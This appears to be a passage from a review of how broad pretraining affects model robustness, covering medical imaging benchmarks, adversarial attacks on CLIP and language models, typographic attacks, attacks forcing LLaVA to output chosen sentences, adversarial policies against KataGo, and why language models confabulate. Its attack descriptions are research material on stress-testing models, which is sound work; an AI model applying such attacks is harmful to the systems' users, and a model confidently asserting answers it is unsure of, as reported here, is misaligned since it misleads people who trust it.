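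Many of the tasks were segmentation, in which the model marks the exact region that an organ or tumour occupies. The usual score is the Dice coefficient. If A is the region the model marks and B is the region an expert marked, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Scores run from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. To test robustness, Ulrich Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one data set and tested it on another whose scans came from different sites, scanners and patients. The table gives the average over seven such pairs. Merlin and CURIA are earlier general models for medical scans, and they were also fine-tuned. The familiar-source score for training from scratch is calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

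| Model | Familiar source | New source | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional network | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

The pretrained network scored 4.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch on scans from a new source, but most of that lead was there before the source changed. If the pretrained network had kept only 87.4% of its score, as the other did, it would still have reached 73.8. So about 3.4 of the 4.5 points come from its higher starting score, and about 1.1 from losing a smaller share of that score. With only seven pairs of data sets, such a small difference in the share kept is weak evidence of greater robustness. A hospital would still prefer the pretrained network, because it cares about the score on its own scans.

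On scans from new sources, Merlin did no better than a model trained from scratch, and CURIA did much worse. On a wider set of 34 segmentation tasks, none of the earlier general models beat nnU-Net, which adjusts its design to each data set and trains from scratch. The newer nnFoundation beat nnU-Net by 1.9 points on average. Earlier claims that pretrained models had overtaken nnU-Net often rested on narrower tests.

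On one data set of pancreas scans, a specialist network with a design matched to the scans beat a pretrained network with a fixed design, but combining pretraining with the matched design worked best. The fixed design scored 56.5 when trained from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining, while the matched design scored 63.7 from scratch and 67.0 with pretraining.

Pretraining made the convolutional network worse at classifying whole scans, although it helped the other network, a vision transformer, on the same tasks. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in missing parts teaches a convolutional network about local detail, which is less useful for classifying a whole scan.

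### General models against medical ones

A hospital can also buy a model that someone else has pretrained on medical data. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared such models with general models from the same families. They tested 18 models on 12 data sets of X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs, eye scans and other images. The medical models, pretrained on up to millions of medical images, specialized in medicine rather than in a single task.

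The models had to diagnose a disease in half of the tests and answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about an image in the other half. The diagnosis score was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the general models' average lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the medical models did better.

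| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both used as they are | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| General model adapted, medical model used as it is | 18 (5 to 31) | 9 (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image outside the medical model's pretraining | 5 (−1 to 11) | 6 (0 to 11) |

Without adaptation, the medical models did better, but the difference was clear only on the questions. Adapting the general model reversed the result. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, adaptation raised the general models' average from 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model. The adaptation changed only a small part of the model, but it used more than 220,000 labelled X-rays. The comparison in the middle row is also uneven because only the general model was trained on the task.

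In the bottom row, both models had the same training, and the general ones were slightly ahead, though for diagnosis the interval includes zero. One of the data sets, PAPILA, has only 56 test images, so a few answers could change its result a lot. The models had also trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind of image before the test, so the result suggests that general models are at least as good at learning a new kind of image, but not that they cope better with one they haven't trained on.

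### The images that defeat a specialist

In *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025) used Google's Gemini, through its image generator Nano Banana, to outline polyps in the bowel, blood vessels in the eye and tumours in breast ultrasound scans. Gemini had no training for these tasks. For each task, the researchers ran a specialist network on a full test set and kept the 5% of images on which it did best and the 5% on which it did worst. The table gives average Dice scores.

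| Task | Images | Specialist | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Specialist's best 5% | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Polyps | Specialist's worst 5% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Blood vessels | Specialist's best 5% | 91.5% | 62.4% |
| Blood vessels | Specialist's worst 5% | 58.7% | 28.3% |
| Breast tumours | Specialist's best 5% | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| Breast tumours | Specialist's worst 5% | 3.1% | 21.1% |

On polyps and tumours, the specialist missed the target almost completely in its worst images, while Gemini found part of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that broad training gave Gemini a general sense of what an object looks like, which still helps when a polyp doesn't resemble those in the specialist's training data.

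As with ImageNet-A, the choice of images makes this comparison hard to judge. A model that fails on different images would look better than the specialist on the specialist's worst 5%, even if it were less robust overall. The test would be fairer if a third model or a doctor picked the hard images.

The blood vessel result is more informative because the specialist scored twice as high as Gemini even though the selection worked against it. Vessels are thin and faint, so the task depends more on precise tracing than on a general idea of objects.

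Gemini's advantage on a few hard images would also not make up for a deficit on ordinary ones. Suppose that on 95% of polyp images it trails by 9.7 points, as it did on the specialist's best ones, and that on the other 5% it leads by 19.3. The specialist's overall lead is then

0.95 × 9.7 − 0.05 × 19.3 ≈ 8.3 points

Combining Gemini with the specialist could work better than using either alone, but only if the hospital can tell which images the specialist gets wrong. Even then, Gemini's Dice score of 24% is too low for its outline to replace a doctor's.

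### Rewording the same patient's case

Medical language models face a different kind of shift, because two doctors may describe the same patient in different words. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, pairing general ones with medical ones of the same family and similar size. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical data sets and generated ten rewordings of each.

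A small change in wording can change the facts. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" share most of their words, and common similarity measures may score them as close. The researchers therefore used a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if it and the original each followed from the other. Another language model then checked the remaining rewordings, and a clinical expert audited them.

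Neither medical nor general models were consistently more stable. Several medical models and some strong general ones were among the most stable, and the result depended mostly on the particular model. Changes in a model's stated confidence also predicted poorly whether its answer would change. Medical training apparently doesn't teach a model to treat two descriptions of the same case alike, even though it adds medical knowledge.

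### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Differences between hospitals can mislead a model in a way that ordinary tests miss, particularly in pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain and scan slides slightly differently, so a slide carries traces of where it came from. A pretrained model can pick up these traces along with the shapes of the cells.

Suppose one cancer centre supplied most of the cancerous slides for fine-tuning. A classifier built on the pretrained model could learn to label slides with that centre's stain as cancerous. It would do well on more slides from the same hospitals, then fail at a hospital with a similar stain and mostly healthy patients. Broader pretraining wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining does little to counter biases in the fine-tuning data.

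Few of the medical comparisons address the problem. Zhong and colleagues included a pathology data set, but they sorted their data by type of image, not by hospital, scanner or patient group. The new-source tests for nnFoundation used data from different hospitals, but the data were radiology scans rather than pathology slides. A hospital choosing a pathology model would need to test it on slides from hospitals that supplied none of the fine-tuning data, and check that it doesn't group slides by where they came from.

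### The pattern, and what else could explain it

The table compares a specialist trained from scratch with the two ways of using a general model. It leaves out the comparisons between general and medical models because they include no specialist trained from scratch.

| Change in conditions | General model as it is | Adapted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Robots: lighting, cameras and textures (simulated) | About level | Ahead, by more than in normal conditions |
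| Robots: new objects and clutter | About level | Ahead |
| Robots: new station | Behind | Ahead |
| Scans: new site, scanner and patients | Not tested | Ahead for the best model, with a similar share of the score lost |
| Specialist's worst images: polyps and tumours | Ahead, but with low scores | Not tested |
| Specialist's worst images: blood vessels | Well behind | Not tested |

Much of the general models' success comes from adaptation, even though fine-tuning can also make models less robust. But broadly pretrained models usually differ from the specialists in other ways too, and some of those differences could produce the same pattern.

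Differences in size can confound these comparisons. Gemini is presumably far larger than the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, so its results on hard images may be due as much to its size as to the breadth of its training. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of medical models, OpenAI's o3, a large general model used without adaptation, did better on the hardest set of questions than smaller general models adapted with limited data. The robot and radiology experiments avoid this problem by using the same type of network on both sides.

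Larger models don't always do better, though. Ma and colleagues built ABot-M0 around four sizes of the same general model and trained each version on a set of two-armed robot tasks. Average success rose from 80.6% with 0.8 billion parameters to 85.5% with 4 billion, then fell to 83.8% with 9 billion. They trained each size only once, so chance may explain part of the drop.

The amount of data is harder to separate from its breadth. Toyota pretrained its adapted policy on 1,700 hours of demonstrations that it didn't use for the single-task policy. When the team pretrained on a quarter of its own tasks, then half, then all of them, and finally added the public data, performance on new tasks rose at each step, at least when there were few demonstrations for fine-tuning. But each step added both tasks and hours. To show that variety matters, a study would need to compare policies trained on the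 same number of hours of demonstrations, some covering a few tasks and others covering many. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say whether their gains come from the number of scans, their diversity or the way they selected them.

A general model's training data may also have included the test conditions. Toyota's new-station test used stations that had supplied no fine-tuning data for the task. But the broad training included demonstrations from all nine of the team's robot stations, so the general policy, unlike the single-task policy, had probably been trained on other tasks at the test station. The test therefore fairly represents a factory with many robots, but it is weaker evidence about performance in a place absent from the training data. The new objects are a better test of performance under unfamiliar conditions, because the team chose ones it believed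 were absent from the pretraining data.

ABot-M0's results on the two-armed tasks show how much exposure to changed scenes during training can matter. The training data included demonstrations in both clean and randomly changed scenes, and for every model size, success rates in the two were within a point of each other. This small gap is therefore not strong evidence that the models can handle kinds of changes they weren't trained on.

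Only the developer can usually check what a web-trained model's training data contained. Zhong and colleagues kept their test images out of fine-tuning but couldn't rule out that some models had been pretrained on them, and Gemini may have been trained on the public images that Zhang and colleagues used. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues controlled their own data and removed 88,477 scans that overlapped with the test sets or other known benchmarks. Their results are therefore less likely to be affected by test images in the training data. Theirs is also the comparison in which pretraining made the least difference to the share of accuracy lost.

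## Does breadth protect a model against inputs designed to fool it?

Broad pretraining alone gives almost no protection against deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for the change that most lowers a model's accuracy, whereas a new hospital or a moved camera may lower it by accident. CLIP, which did well on sketches and cluttered photographs, gets nearly every picture wrong once an attacker can adjust the pixels by amounts too small to see. Broad data does help when developers also train the model on pictures altered this way.

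### The standard test

A digital picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In the standard test, the attacker may change each number by at most ε. Common limits are two or four steps on a 255-step brightness scale (2/255 and 4/255). Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, think a user might notice the larger change by looking closely. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit:

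robust accuracy = share of pictures with f(x + δ) = y for every δ that has all |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the attacker's list of changes.

Nobody can test every δ, because there are too many. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and at ε = 2/255 each can take up to five whole-number values, which allows up to 5^150,528 versions of the picture. Testers instead search for a δ that fools the model by adjusting the pixels step by step, as an attacker would, and count the picture as safe if they don't find one. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better search may lower. Schlarmann and colleagues found that one of their attacks was much less effective with 500 search steps than with 10,000.

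The size of that search space is also why variety in training doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a classifier decides by adding up n pixel numbers, each multiplied by a weight of size w. If every pixel changes by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

ε · w · √n

An attacker chooses the harmful direction for every pixel, so nothing cancels and the total moves by

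ε · w · n

The attacker's change is √n times as large, or 388 times for a picture of this size. Real networks often behave roughly like a weighted sum when the input changes very slightly. Training on more styles, lighting and noise reduces errors on changes that occur by chance, but the attacker's combination almost never occurs that way.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured something closer to the average case. They tested 36 vision models on pictures with random colour changes, geometric overlays, blur and artistic styles, without using the models' internal calculations to optimise the changes. A tenfold increase in training data went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually train on more data, so the researchers also estimated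 the two effects together:

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, increasing the training data from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion, with the model's size fixed, lowers the failure rate by only about 2 points. The best model, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected pictures. The amount of data mattered little even against changes that were not tailored to the model.

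### Ordinary CLIP under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a large CLIP model on ImageNet and 13 other data sets, which included cars, flowers, sketches and satellite pictures. Across those 13, its average accuracy was 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 0.0% on pictures altered by up to ε = 2/255.

Models trained only on ImageNet are vulnerable too, though in some tests less so. In a pilot study, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP and ImageNet versions of the same networks at ε = 8/255. When the attacker had full access to the network, most attacks brought both versions close to zero accuracy. When the attacker could see only the network's outputs, one attack reduced the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to 57.9% accuracy, about three quarters of its usual score, and the CLIP version to 30.5%, about half of its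 usual score. The CLIP version did better on some pictures designed to fool a different ImageNet network, probably because that network had more in common with the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 than with CLIP.

Systems built on CLIP also have this weakness. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two models that describe pictures in words, use the same CLIP image encoder with different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to fool OpenFlamingo and then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's description score fell from 115.5 on unaltered pictures to 25.5 on the altered ones. The researchers also tried to make LLaVA produce particular sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each of six sentences. At ε = 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded.

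### Training on attacked pictures

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it to resist. If L is the model's loss and θ its internal numbers, the aim is

min over θ of Σ_i [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x_i + δ, y_i) ]

The inner step finds a harmful change to each training picture, and the outer step adjusts the model to do better on the changed pictures.

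Two versions of this method fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the model to give attacked pictures the right ImageNet label. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, trains the encoder without labels to keep its output for an attacked picture close to the original CLIP's output for the unaltered one. This fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 data sets other than ImageNet.

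| CLIP version | Unaltered | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The FARE model trained at 4/255 loses 12 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the corresponding TeCoA model loses 19. The losses are largest on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. FARE training cut accuracy on unaltered satellite pictures from 62.6% to 18.3%, removing much of what broad pretraining had provided. Some of the accuracy that remains under attack is also no better than chance. On tissue slides, where the only answers are tumour or no tumour, the FARE model scored 50% with or without an attack, as it would if it gave every slide the same answer.

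Some defences avoid retraining by altering each incoming picture to disrupt any attack it may contain. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use CLIP's own encoder to push a suspicious picture away from where the attacker moved it. They report gains on 16 data sets with no noticeable loss on clean pictures, but note that attackers have got around earlier defences of this kind by designing attacks for them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that strong random transformations made an ordinary model about as robust as specially trained ones, but the attacker in their test did not know about the transformations.

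### Misled by writing

An attacker can sometimes fool a model without calculating anything. If someone sticks a paper label reading "lamp" on a kettle, CLIP may call the kettle a lamp.

Wang, Jia and colleagues tested this by writing the name of a randomly chosen wrong class across each picture, eight times for ImageNet and four times for CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. CLIP's average accuracy on the marked pictures was about 35 points lower than that of models trained on ImageNet. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. Its last column gives the share of pictures for which the model chose the written class.

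| Network | Training | Without writing | With writing | Gave the written class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | CLIP | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |
| ResNet-50x16, a larger network | CLIP | 70.7% | 28.0% | 50.2% |

The 35 points overstate the effect of the writing, because CLIP was already behind on pictures without it. Across the four pairs of matching networks on ImageNet, CLIP trailed by an average of 15.7 points before the writing was added and 38.7 after, so the writing accounts for 23 points of the later gap. That is still a large effect, and the last column shows that it comes from CLIP giving the written answer, which the ImageNet models almost never did. The ImageNet models lost a few points, perhaps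 because the letters covered part of the object.

Broad training created this weakness. Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front or a packet, so an encoder that can read those words matches more pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lamp", and the written word "lamp" makes the picture match that phrase more closely. A model trained on ImageNet labels has no text encoder, and its training did little to teach it what written words mean, so it processes the label on the kettle only as a pattern of dark marks.

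Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the problem to particular parts of the image encoder, called attention heads, that carry information about text. Suppressing them improved accuracy on pictures with misleading writing by up to 46.9% and lowered general accuracy by up to 1%. The repair works by removing some of the model's ability to read, presumably a drawback in a system that needs to read signs or labels.

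The weakness extends beyond the original CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. If a robot uses such a model to find objects, a printed word in the room can make it pick up the wrong one.

CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable to small changes in its input. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used CLIP to sort news stories by topic and let an attacker change one character in each. Under this attack, ordinary CLIP sorted 44.5% of the stories correctly, compared with 63.3% for a version whose text encoder had been adversarially trained.

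### Broad data with adversarial training

TeCoA and FARE add robustness at the end of training, using a narrow data set. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used attacked pictures throughout the image encoder's training. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, which has more than a billion captioned web pictures. The table compares ΔCLIP with ordinary CLIP and TeCoA. The attacks use ε = 4/255, and ordinary CLIP scored 0% under attack on every set.

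| Test pictures | Ordinary CLIP, unaltered | TeCoA, unaltered | TeCoA, attacked | ΔCLIP, unaltered | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.9% | 42.5% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 61.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 39.6% | 13.1% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Car models | 79.4% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Satellite pictures | 61.4% | 22.5% | 6.5% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

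FARE scored 35.4% on attacked ImageNet pictures, so ΔCLIP leads both fine-tuned models even on the data set used to fine-tune them. Its lead is much larger on cars and on objects in varied scenes, and its accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures is less than 2 points below CLIP's. But on satellite pictures, ΔCLIP is much less accurate than CLIP without an attack, and it gets almost none right under attack.

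The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data variety. ΔCLIP is a larger network with a modified training method, and it processed about 5.8 billion attacked pictures, counting repeats. The fine-tuned models went through ImageNet twice, or about 2.6 million pictures. At this scale, adversarial training also requires much more computation, often adding 5 to 10 times that of ordinary training.

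*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives better evidence about the data, because it compares ways of fine-tuning CLIP. Adversarial fine-tuning on noisy, captioned web pictures made CLIP more robust at ε = 1/255 than earlier methods that used ImageNet. One of those earlier methods made CLIP much more robust on ImageNet but helped less on other versions of the same classes. The researchers also had another model write captions for ImageNet's pictures and trained CLIP on those. This beat the earlier methods too, but by less than web data did, which suggests that the captions and the pictures both contribute. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) also found in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* that detailed captions help. Their method, which fine-tunes CLIP on captioned ImageNet pictures, produced the most robust model on 12 of 16 other data sets.

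The order of training also matters. Malik and colleagues found that image encoders adversarially pretrained on web pictures and captions stayed robust when connected to a language model, while encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet gave much weaker protection. When they adversarially trained a complete system built on ordinary CLIP, it became worse on both clean and attacked pictures. A similar attempt in *Double Visual Defense* made the model unusable. Developers may therefore have to build robustness into the general model early, because adding it to a finished system can fail.

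Even this robustness holds only for the kind of change the developers trained against. *Double Visual Defense* reports attacks on its most robust picture-describing models at ε = 16/255, well beyond the limits used in training. The altered pictures seemed to contain written fragments of the sentence that the attacker wanted the models to produce.

### Larger language models

Attacks on text work differently, because an attacker swaps or adds whole characters and words. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as spotting spam. The main attack used the model's internal calculations to choose ten tokens, or short pieces of text, and added them to the end of each input.

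Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same collection of text, so these results can't show whether more varied text would help.

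Adversarial training was far more dependable. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total. They also resisted the attack better when the added text was in a new place, 90% of the way through the input. No model resisted it reliably when the text was at the beginning.

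Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. If D is the computation spent on adversarial training, the computation A that an attacker needs to keep a fixed success rate grows roughly as

A ∝ Dˢ

For every model size they studied, s was below 1. If the defender doubles D, the attacker can keep up by multiplying A by 2ˢ, which is less than 2. At s = 0.5, for example, the attacker would need about 41% more. But larger models started from a better position, and the researchers think defence could eventually take fewer resources than attack if that trend continues. This is a projection, since their largest models are small by current standards.

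In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, which score the answers of other language models. The attacker edits a worse answer until it scores higher than a better one. Training against one type of attack often failed to protect the models against others, but training against several types together made them strongly robust and also improved their ordinary performance.

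*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models and reached a more favourable conclusion about size than Howe and colleagues did. The researchers put wrong labels on some of the solved examples in a prompt, and larger models generally tolerated more wrong labels. Models that scored below 70% with correct examples tolerated almost none. Size may have helped more consistently here because flipping labels is a milder test than searching for the exact words that defeat a particular model. Flipping labels is closer to the average-case tests in which larger vision models also did better.

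### Superhuman Go programs

Specializing in a narrow task doesn't protect a model either. KataGo plays only the board game Go, and plays it better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. The program was not a strong Go player, but won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

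KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacking program then beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. It used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. The trick worked less well when KataGo had more time to search ahead.

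## Do broad models know when they do not know?

A model that doesn't know an answer can avoid a mistake by saying so. To do that, it has to notice that the input is unfamiliar or that its answer is probably wrong, and then decline to answer. Broad pretraining seems to make models better at noticing, but whether they decline depends more on how developers train and grade them afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement was a sign that the model didn't know, and developers can detect such signs by asking a question several times. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were right.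 Models often have information about their own uncertainty but answer anyway. Anthropic reported the same problem in a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, which in "a surprising number of cases" confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

A model can be well calibrated and still not distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose a model will always get five of ten questions right and has a 10% chance on each of the others, for an average of 5.5 right. If it reports 55% confidence on all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to decline. If it reports 100% on the first five and 10% on the others, it is equally well calibrated and can decline the ones it will probably get wrong.

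### Unfamiliar pictures

Narrow classifiers can also be highly confident about inputs that look nothing like their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019 for ReLU networks, a common type of network that repeatedly takes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

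Now multiply all the pixel values in a picture by a growing number α. Beyond some point the input stays in one region, where the score for class k is

z_k = a_k · α + b_k

With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))). If a_1 exceeds a_2 by 0.5 and the constants are equal, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10, and it approaches 100% as α grows and the input becomes less like the training data. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data. Even so, high confidence from such a network does not prove that the input is familiar.

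Pretraining helps models recognize what they do not know. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pretrained image classifiers were better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than classifiers trained from scratch. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan found in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that large pretrained transformers improved detection even when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. A likely reason is that learning only to tell kettles from chairs doesn't require features that describe a saxophone, while a pretrained network already has those features and can use them to distinguish a saxophone from both.

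Fort and colleagues also gave CLIP the names of things that don't belong, which a fixed classifier can't use. The retailer from the earlier example could add "a musical instrument" and "an animal" to its 65 household objects and reject any picture that best matches one of the additions. This works only for the kinds of unfamiliar objects that the retailer thinks of. The pretraining data also probably included many of the objects that these tests count as unfamiliar, so the gains may be smaller for objects that are rare on the web.

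In all these methods, someone has to add a rule for rejecting inputs. CLIP had no such rule in Radford and colleagues' pet-breed test, but the five human participants could answer "I don't know". Before seeing any examples, they named 53.7% of the pictures correctly, and 69.7% of those they attempted, so they declined about 23% and got about 23% wrong. After seeing one example of each breed, they named 75.7% correctly, and 78.5% of those they attempted, so they declined about 4% and got about 21% wrong.

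Nearly all of the improvement came from pictures that people would previously have declined, while their share of wrong answers hardly changed. They had a fairly good idea of which breeds they didn't know, and a single example was often enough for them to learn one.

Zero-shot CLIP couldn't decline to answer, and it was right on 93.5% of the pictures. It still made far fewer mistakes than the people did because it was much better at identifying the breeds. That advantage would disappear with a picture of a rabbit, which people would immediately decline to label.

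### When guessing pays

A language model can answer any question with "I don't know", but most tests give it no reason to. Suppose a model takes a 100-question exam, knows 60 of the answers, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it can expect 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones in total. If it declines them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The table shows its expected score under different penalties for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining.

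| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesses the other 40 | Declines the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 point | 28 | 60 |
| 9 points | −260 | 60 |

With no penalty, a 10% guess is worth 0.1 points and beats "I don't know", which is worth nothing. With a penalty of k points, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, so guessing pays only if

p > k(1 − p), or equivalently p > k / (1 + k)

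A penalty of one point makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points only above 90%.

### Rare facts and the incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why language models still confabulate after developers have tried to stop them. Their explanation of why the errors first arise, during pretraining, doesn't depend on grading.

Some facts follow no pattern. A model can work out how to spell a new word from similar words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a birthday isn't in the training text, the model has learned only that questions about birthdays usually get a date for an answer, so it will tend to produce a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

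To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for a different purpose. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one that hasn't appeared at all. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, roughly 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text doesn't give. Kalai and Vempala first derived a limit on errors from this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version, which also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, has the following form and holds with at least 99% probability:

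error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. With s = 20%, δ = 0 and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, because the third term is large. With 100 million examples, it rises to 18%.

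The δ term matters because a model can avoid these errors by being badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question-and-answer database with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never confabulates, but it is a poor model of how people write, and ordinary pretraining pushes models to imitate that writing well. They conclude that such errors are expected in a model that has only been pretrained but are not inevitable in a finished system.

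The formula also suggests why broader training data don't remove the problem. A larger collection repeats many facts that a smaller one mentioned once, but it also adds obscure people and places that appear only once. The share of facts that appear only once therefore needn't fall as the collection grows, and the problem depends on that share. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues review finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

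After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge progress undermine this effort. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false claim. Later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores.

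One proposed remedy is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for confabulation. Each question would state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The model could then use the stated target to decide whether to answer. If the target is hidden, no single model is best for all users, since some may be better served by a cautious model and others by one that answers more readily.

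Parts of this account are open to challenge. The formula covers arbitrary facts that can be stated in only one way. It is of little help with a long biography that contains one false sentence, or with errors of reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted letters reliably, so a better model fixed that mistake without any change in grading. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and Kalai and colleagues leave these out of their formal analysis.

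The argument about incentives is simple mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of today's confabulation comes from benchmark scoring. Developers may also train for confident answers because users prefer them. A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline only where it can already tell its weak answers from its strong ones.

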